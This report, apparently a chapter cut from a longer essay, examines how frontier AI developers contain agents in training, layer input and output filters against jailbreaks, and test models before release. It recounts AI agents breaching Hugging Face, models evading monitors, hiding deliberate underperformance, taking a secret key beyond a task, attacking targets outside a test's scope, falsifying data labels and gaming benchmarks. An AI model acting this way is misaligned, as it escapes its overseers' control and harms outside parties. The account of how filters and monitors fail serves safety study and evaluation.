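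The isolation is also incomplete, because the systems that run and monitor experiments need some outside connections, for instance to record measurements and verify users. OpenAI had teams of its most capable hacking models attack copies of its infrastructure, using hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the models found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services, each giving limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it has fixed these weaknesses, and that none offered an easy route out that an agent could also have hidden from the monitors.

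One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Its developers had fixed the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. A company that contains its agents carefully can still depend on thousands of small programs like this that it did not write.

Outside evaluators have been more cautious than OpenAI. On 22 October the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then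 OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. The Hugging Face breach was therefore the worst of many incidents, although most of the others may have been minor.

By 18 November, OpenAI was reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors every internal use of a frontier model with tools. That would close the coverage gap it admitted in August. It now also prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says it relies so heavily on containment during training because reliable alignment is lacking. It has also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting the company's own safety standards required more time.

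Whether such measures last will depend partly on how much they burden research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that truly separating AI data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams inside them, "in Iowa or somewhere". He doubted that the security benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that thousands of researchers constantly create and change training environments and need many outside resources to do it. The offline world is a less burdensome compromise, and Anthropic has taken a similar step by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI intends to keep its restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not specified what those safeguards would have to achieve.

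## How much do deployment safeguards reduce the risk?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's later tests suggest those safeguards would have prevented the breach. OpenAI is judging its own work, but the claim points to the best reply to worries about both training data and weak safeguards, which is that the risk depends on the whole system around a model, and a developer can make that system safe without fully understanding the model.

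Electricians rely on the same idea. They can't say when or why a particular appliance will fail, but a fuse cuts the current whatever the cause. A dangerous fact or habit that a model picked up from the web can do harm only through text that a person reads or a command that a computer runs. If software blocks the text, checks the command and shuts out people who keep trying to get around it, the developer doesn't need to know which documents the fact or habit came from, or which of many possible models the training produced. So someone can accept everything researchers have found about underspecification and emergent misalignment and still think the risk is small. Testers can also measure how well a filter works by counting the attacks that get past it, whereas they can't count tendencies that nobody has thought of.

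The comparison with a fuse is limited because a deployment safeguard, unlike a fuse, has to work against people who probe it, learn from each failure and share what they find. Its value therefore depends on how it performs under attack.

### One request through the layers

Anthropic gives help with purifying a restricted chemical as an example of what its filters should stop. If a customer asks for this help plainly, the model will probably refuse, because post-training taught it to. He may then try a jailbreak, a way of presenting a request so that the safeguards fail to stop it. Refusal training alone can be weak against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic test on chemical weapons in which a Claude model without other protection refused only 14 per cent of jailbreak attempts. Newer models may do better. In OpenAI's own jailbreak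 tests for hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent.

The customer's message also goes through an input filter, a separate model that can stop the request before any answer appears. An output filter then checks the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off mid-sentence.

Account monitoring tracks what a customer does over time. Thirty blocked questions in an evening are stronger evidence of misuse than one odd question about solvents. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers risky, and it monitors more of their activity. It also searches for misuse that has already happened. The company has not said how many attackers these measures stop.

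Access limits determine what each customer can use. When OpenAI released Astra, it planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first and to other defenders later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI does not rely on any one of these layers. It wrote in documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6* that "no single safeguard is sufficient" against determined misuse. It also warned Astra's users that the extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

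### How Anthropic built its filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of input and output filters. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. The allowed list matters because a filter trained only on dangerous examples tends to block harmless questions on the same subject.

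A language model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for every category. The researchers produced more examples by translating these, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned language models on all the examples to act as filters. At every token, the output filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer is cut off if the estimate passes a set threshold.

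To test an early version of its safeguards, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a subject. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, though some attackers extracted part of the information.

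This early version also refused far too many harmless requests for Anthropic to sell it. The researchers built a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts they had kept out of its training. It blocked more than 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for refusal training alone. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic's announcement reported these modest increases alongside the thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak, but the jailbreak result came from the early version.

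### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing needed for filtering. Anthropic first replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and answer together, because some answers look harmless without the question. This worked better but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic then added a first-stage filter that uses less computing and passes only suspicious conversations to the combined filter.

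In the final design the cheap filter is a probe, which reads the internal activity that the guarded model produces anyway. It multiplies each number in that activity by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here *a* is the list of activity values at a token, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of conversations to the second filter. For those, the system combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

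Attackers tested each design with eight weapons questions. The table counts an attack as serious if it got the model to answer at least six of them in half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table shows the computing each design uses relative to the oldest design.

| Design | Computing | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
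| One filter that reads both | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive filter | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The newest filters need much less computing than the oldest, and the evidence for this is convincing. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the filters' computing as a share of what the guarded model itself uses. If the oldest design still added about 24 per cent, as in 2025, the newest would add less than 1 per cent, though this is a rough estimate because the guarded models differ. With so little extra computing needed, a company has little excuse for leaving these filters off a product.

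The gain in strength is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest design and found one serious attack, which took 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions. But at the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious attacks on average, and chance alone would bring that down to one or none about 12 per cent of the time:

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

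The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards partway through the series. The paid attackers were not the strongest available. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A service that refuses 0.05 per cent of 10 million daily requests would turn away 5,000 a day. If ten of the 10 million came from people who wanted weapons, and the filter caught nine, about one refusal in 555 would be of a dangerous request. The company therefore can't treat a single refusal as evidence of bad intent, which is a good reason to look at the account's history. In the researchers' tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did, so chemists and biologists will have harmless requests refused more often than most people.

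### How long outside experts need

Anthropic ran or paid for all of these tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks the safeguards of several companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden information obtained with these jailbreaks was nearly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

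AISI therefore measures safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. It compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards with an already public weakness. Defeating the second's took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

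The fortyfold improvement is real, but it comes from two models in the category that companies defend best. AISI found that some other recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Protection can also vary within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request.

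More capable models are not necessarily better defended. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work a company puts into its defences and where it applies them. This is encouraging, because any developer can decide to do that work. It also means that a company's success in blocking biological weapons misuse does not indicate how well it defends against fraud.

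Safeguards against hacking requests have improved since then, but defeating them still takes little effort. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert time may become a less useful measure of safeguard strength.

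Developers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's documentation for that family of models, reports more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent looking for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to one chip running for 80 years. Developers can fix the weaknesses they find before release, but an attacker needs only one that the search missed.

Seven hours of expert work would deter many individuals, but not a government or an organised gang. It would no longer deter individuals if someone shared the result. The delay gives more protection if the company notices and fixes new jailbreaks quickly. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock response team to do this, but it has not published how long a fix typically takes.

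### The arithmetic of layers

If three filters each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

If the filters all miss the same requests, the share is 10 per cent, and two of the three are useless. The truth for real systems lies somewhere between, but a little overlap does most of the damage. Imagine that 1 per cent of dangerous requests use a disguise that defeats all three filters every time. For each filter to miss 10 per cent overall, it must miss about 9.1 per cent of the rest. The share that gets through is then:

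0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 per cent

That leak rate is 11 times what it would be if the filters failed independently. A fourth filter of the same kind would lower it only to about 1.0 per cent, because nearly everything that still gets through uses the disguise. If the failures were independent, a fourth filter would cut the leak rate tenfold.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. With a 0.1 per cent chance of success on each try, someone who makes 1,000 independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). If the company closes the account after 20 tries, the chance falls to 2 per cent. Account monitoring can therefore limit the number of tries, which another filter can't do, provided that the attacker can't open fifty accounts.

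Some evidence suggests that real filters are partly independent. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their filters scored about 7,000 recorded attack conversations. The probe agreed less with a separate filter than two separate filters agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with those of a small separate filter also stopped more attacks than averaging two separate filters' scores, while using less computing. A plausible reason is that the probe reads the guarded model's internal activity, while the separate filters read only the text.

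But that test used old attacks that nobody had designed to defeat the probe. The filters also learned from similar examples, so a kind of danger missing from the constitution could pass all of them. Universal jailbreaks are stronger evidence that the layers can fail together. Each one defeats all the layers on question after question, and AISI found one in every system it tested. A company that multiplies its filters' separate error rates will get a combined rate that is accurate for careless users but far too low for skilled ones.

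Layers can also fail together because of ordinary software errors. During the 2025 test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues discovered that the output filter had correctly detected the harmful answers, but a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after each detection.

A jailbreak that defeats a safeguard may still make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard science test using two jailbreaks of a kind that had beaten the oldest safeguard design. Its score fell from 74 per cent to 32 with one and 49 with the other. The researchers find this only somewhat reassuring, because the wide gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find one that weakens the model less. AISI apparently found such jailbreaks.

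### Is safety a property of the model or of its setting?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message that asks someone to open a link before a deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never shows the model. To refuse to write such emails, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too.

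A model that never wrote a false sentence could still help produce propaganda by accurately summarising real news for someone who then added a misleading frame. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse belong where the harm would occur, for example in email scanners, lists of malicious links and fake-account detection. They allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

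They also thought that companies would find it easier to identify a malicious customer afterwards, from hundreds of requests, than to judge each request as it arrived. Later work on filters partly supports this. When Anthropic's filter could see the question along with the answer, attackers found serious jailbreaks about half as often per attempt. The added context improved the filter's judgements, and an account's history provides even more context.

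But filters have worked better than their argument suggests in subjects where few people have an innocent reason to ask. AISI makes this point about biological weapons, where companies can block a narrow set of requests without annoying many customers. Hacking is closer to the phishing example, because the person repairing a flaw and the person exploiting it start by asking the same question. OpenAI gives vetted defenders separate access, which amounts to an admission that the model can't distinguish them from attackers.

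Later evidence also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. They wrote that information about pathogens is easy to find and that the hard part for a terrorist is the laboratory work. AISI has since found that people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet. AISI also reports that novices have succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. Neither result shows that a novice could make a weapon, but models do seem to help with the laboratory work.

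A writer posting as Cullen replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This seems right, and in practice the companies use both, combining refusals, filters and account checks. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor did not call work on models useless.

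### Harm that begins inside the company

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and said their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to models that exploit flaws in their scoring. The Hugging Face breach shows why. In misuse, a person hides a bad purpose from the model. There was no such person at OpenAI, and at least one agent had enough information to note that the attack was arguably unauthorised. The environment still mattered a great deal, since better containment would have stopped the attack. But the agents had taken control of part of that environment, so its safety depended on how the model tended to behave.

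Most deployment safeguards do nothing in such a case. There is no customer account to monitor, and access limits restrict outsiders but not the company's own agents. Testers also have to switch off the hacking filters to measure hacking ability. So even if product safeguards would have prevented the breach, as claimed, that is little reassurance about tests that have to run without them.

OpenAI now treats misuse and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to harm, and says the latter can occur during development as well as after release. When Astra uses tools for customers, OpenAI monitors its reasoning and actions and can stop the task automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing power this requires as significant, and reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade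 the monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks, and it went undetected when it deliberately did badly on tests.

Those failures occurred because testers asked for them, and OpenAI found that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. But a monitor that a model can evade on request protects people only as long as the model doesn't try. This limits the fuse analogy more than jailbreaks do, because a fuse works regardless of the appliance. OpenAI calls alignment its primary protection and monitoring an additional layer, and says that monitoring cannot replace alignment as models become more capable. So OpenAI, which has perhaps the most elaborate system of this kind, does not accept the strong claim that a good enough system makes the model's own tendencies unimportant.

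### Why open-weight models lose most of the layers

Users of an open-weight model can remove its filters and refusals, and the developer has no user accounts to monitor and cannot fix weaknesses in downloaded copies. Filtering the pretraining data is one of the few protections that remain in those copies. In October 2026 tests on open-weight protein models, AISI found that this filtering was effective but might not withstand further training.

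These limits matter more because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well on its hacking tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart jointly found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, still trailed the leading closed US models at hacking.

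The safeguards on a closed model therefore protect the public from a given ability for only a limited time. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar hacking skill would appear between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because the gap on AISI's tests may not hold for an ability as advanced as Astra's, and a developer might not release such a model.

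AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer". It can help a lot if defenders use it, for example by using the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good open one. But the safeguards also slow defenders down, and part of the buffer is taken up with working out which users are defenders. OpenAI expected its filters to cause more friction at Astra's launch than it ultimately wants.

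## How much can testing show before release?

A developer that can't use training data to predict how a model will behave can still test the model before release. If those tests show how it behaves, it matters little which of many possible models the web corpus produced. Much of the case for not worrying about training data therefore depends on how much testing can show.

### What each kind of test measures

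A capability test measures the most a model can do, so testers give the model tools, plenty of computing power and few restrictions. The UK institute AISI tests models' hacking abilities this way, according to its *Incident Report*. Testers who restrict a model too much will underestimate it. When AISI raised the usual limits on how much computing power an agent could use, both the measured abilities and the apparent speed of progress changed.

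A behavioural audit measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the tests for the September release, includes an audit in which each task begins just after a second model has blocked a command as unsafe. The agent should then stop or look for a safer approach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in none.

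Adversarial testing measures how hard it is to make a model misbehave. In one common attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. An attacker can keep trying, so the security company Gray Swan estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The estimate was 27.0 per cent against Sol and 8.5 per cent against Astra.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Astra resists attackers better than Sol does, but is much more dangerous if an attack succeeds.

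### From a score to a safeguard

Companies use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 developers. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight described conditions for halting development, though the comparison predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

OpenAI's policy rates models at two main levels. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it could open a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

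For biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, so it chose four tests of that skill. It compared Astra's scores with thresholds based on how experts did. Astra refused some questions, which lowered its score without showing a lack of knowledge, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct.

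| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. The result on the third test depends entirely on how one counts refusals. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, since a jailbreak could expose any capabilities the refusals hide. Astra stayed below all four thresholds for the Critical level in biology, but OpenAI says three of these were difficult to set and calls them preliminary.

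Astra reached a Critical rating for hacking. OpenAI's experts asked it to break into a widely used web browser and then only supervised. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but had no success against a fully hardened target. So the rating depended partly on judgement about which targets and results should count. Because of the rating, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and required it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely.

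Test results can also stop a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models. The decision is good evidence that testing can override a commercial plan, but it is a single case, and OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself.

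### What a clean result allows

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of its uses, and testers run *n* independent tests that resemble those uses. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

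p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. That rate would still mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't establish that. To lower the limit to one failure in 10 million uses, testers would need 30 million tests without a failure.

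Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, as OpenAI reports, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs as well, it would probably have seen nothing wrong:

(1 − 0.0017)^100 ≈ 0.84

An 84 per cent chance of a perfect score would have come from a model that falsifies data about once in 600 runs.

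Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the harm. A chatbot could give 10,000 clumsy answers in 10 million without much consequence, but 10,000 deleted databases would be a disaster. For the worst harms, testing alone can't provide enough evidence in any industry. Engineers would need about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure to show by testing alone that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion standard in US guidance. So they combine tests with knowledge of how each part works and how parts fail together. AI developers mostly lack such knowledge of their models, and testing the finished model can't fully make up for not understanding how training produced it.

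### Tests built from real work

The 3/*n* limit applies only if the tests resemble real use, and they often don't. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

One way to narrow the gap is to build tests from past use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation, restored the files and had Astra produce a new final turn. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses, so nothing Astra did affected a real system. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that seem to belong to a broader misaligned plan.

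On the same tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. Astra's rate is 0.063 per cent, or about 6,300 flags in 10 million similar tasks. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages. Neither model received a level 4 flag, but by the 3/*n* rule, Astra's level 4 rate could still be as high as 0.0055 per cent, or about 550 cases in 10 million tasks.

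Real tasks from OpenAI's own staff are a much better basis for a forecast than invented puzzles, because they include the dull and badly worded requests that people actually make. But the staff's work differs from that of most customers. The simulation also replaced only the last turn of each conversation, so it would miss problems that build up over many turns.

A more serious problem is that the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning. Astra writes down less incriminating reasoning than Sol, so some of the fall in flags may be due to misbehaviour being harder to see. That can't explain the whole improvement, since many of the flagged actions would be visible without the reasoning, but the figures don't show how much it explains.

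### Two tests of the same habit

OpenAI tested whether models would attack systems outside their task by giving them very hard hacking problems and planting an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding software. Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this test, and took the result as some evidence that its training against cheating had carried over to an unfamiliar setting.

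AISI tested nearly the same behaviour and found the opposite. It also gave the models difficult hacking problems, in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available, and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts harmful code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack against a simulated target outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

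OpenAI's test alone suggests that Astra respects the limits of a hacking exercise much better than Sol does, but AISI's test suggests the opposite. Both results can be accurate, because the models may treat a planted server differently from an outside software project. The disagreement means that neither test measures a general respect for limits, and we would expect such a disagreement if training leaves that respect underspecified.

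Instructions made a large difference. In AISI runs that OpenAI reported in its system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

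AISI measured the 29.2 per cent rate with the filters designed to block this activity switched off, and on tasks that few customers set, so it doesn't estimate what happens when customers use Astra. With the filters on, the rate should be much lower, but the test didn't measure it. The figure does show how often the filters would need to block the model in this situation, since its own restraint failed in almost three runs out of ten. Help Net Security reports AISI's view that developers may also need sandboxes and monitoring to prevent harm, and that both may become less reliable as models improve.

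### Models that recognise a test

A test is misleading if the model behaves differently because it has noticed the test. In Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, partly for this reason and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

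Tests built from real work reduce the problem but do not remove it. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 per cent of tasks and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion only covers cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion. AISI estimates that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. A model with that ability could also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

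Convincing test environments are difficult to build. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still named the institute, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research activity.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's supply-chain test might be a simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the open internet. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting against real systems. A model that behaves badly whenever it believes it is being tested is therefore dangerous if it sometimes makes this mistake.

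A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a capability test. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told them to hide it, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. Both models were following instructions, but OpenAI acknowledges that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged on its own initiative. This weakens any argument that a low score proves a model harmless.

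### Behaviour that nobody sets off

A model can have a low average failure rate and still fail every time in a rare situation. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one request in a million, a simulation of 54,218 ordinary tasks would have about a 5 per cent chance of including it. After release, an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time. The 3/*n* rule doesn't limit this risk, because it applies only to requests drawn from ordinary use, and the attacker chooses the request.

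The same applies to unintended effects of training, such as the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues could bring out only with prompts resembling the training data. Testers can look for such behaviour by varying the setting of each test, or by using another model to search for prompts that produce it. They can't try every prompt, so they need some idea of what might trigger the behaviour.

Many of those ideas come from past incidents. OpenAI designed its planted-target test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and AISI based its own on supply-chain attacks that models had recently attempted against real projects. This is sensible, and AISI thinks such methods can be expanded considerably. But it says testers also need to find failures no earlier model has shown, which it calls "an urgent and open technical question". Until they can, an accident may be the first sign of a new kind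 of failure.

### Running out of hard tasks

A capability test stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. METR measures how long a task a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and by then one model had reached that level. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI has retired two older hacking tests for the same reason.

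AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, while Sol failed every time.

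These runs were slow but fairly inexpensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Testers who stopped each run after eight hours would have recorded at least half of each model's successes as failures.

The result does not prove that the models can break into any well-defended company. The simulated network had no security staff to respond, one important Windows protection was off, and a setup error started the models further inside than AISI intended. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, because the models might have achieved more with better tools or human guidance. If a model passes a test every time, the test can't show how much more the model can do.

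Scores can also be too high. AISI has found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with another it remembered from training. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because some unfinished versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a software setting. In each case, somebody had to read what the model did to discover that the score didn't reflect skill alone.

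### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing because they can read a model's full reasoning, test it throughout training and change it when something goes wrong. But they also profit from a result that permits release. Outside testers are more independent but see less. Apollo couldn't read Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors could detect misbehaviour by Astra when it acts as an agent. Customers and outside testers see summaries instead of the model's original reasoning, and AISI found that these were missing for up to 80 per cent of some long hacking runs.

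Even limited outside testing can change the overall assessment of a model. OpenAI's own audits showed Astra improving on Sol in almost every respect, but AISI's supply-chain test showed that it had got worse in one serious respect. OpenAI deserves some credit for describing that test in its own system card. It still released Astra, relying on filters and monitoring to contain the problem.

Evaluators can publish test results too late to inform a release decision. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published the Zero Energy results, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested an earlier version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. AISI may have shared its findings with the company sooner, but customers and other governments could not have used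 them before publication.

AISI has described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. METR notes that California already requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess dangerous capability thresholds. Illinois will require outside auditors from 2028. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported the failures and acted on them. These checks would make bad results harder to ignore, but they would not extend what a narrow test covers.

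### From test results to a safety case

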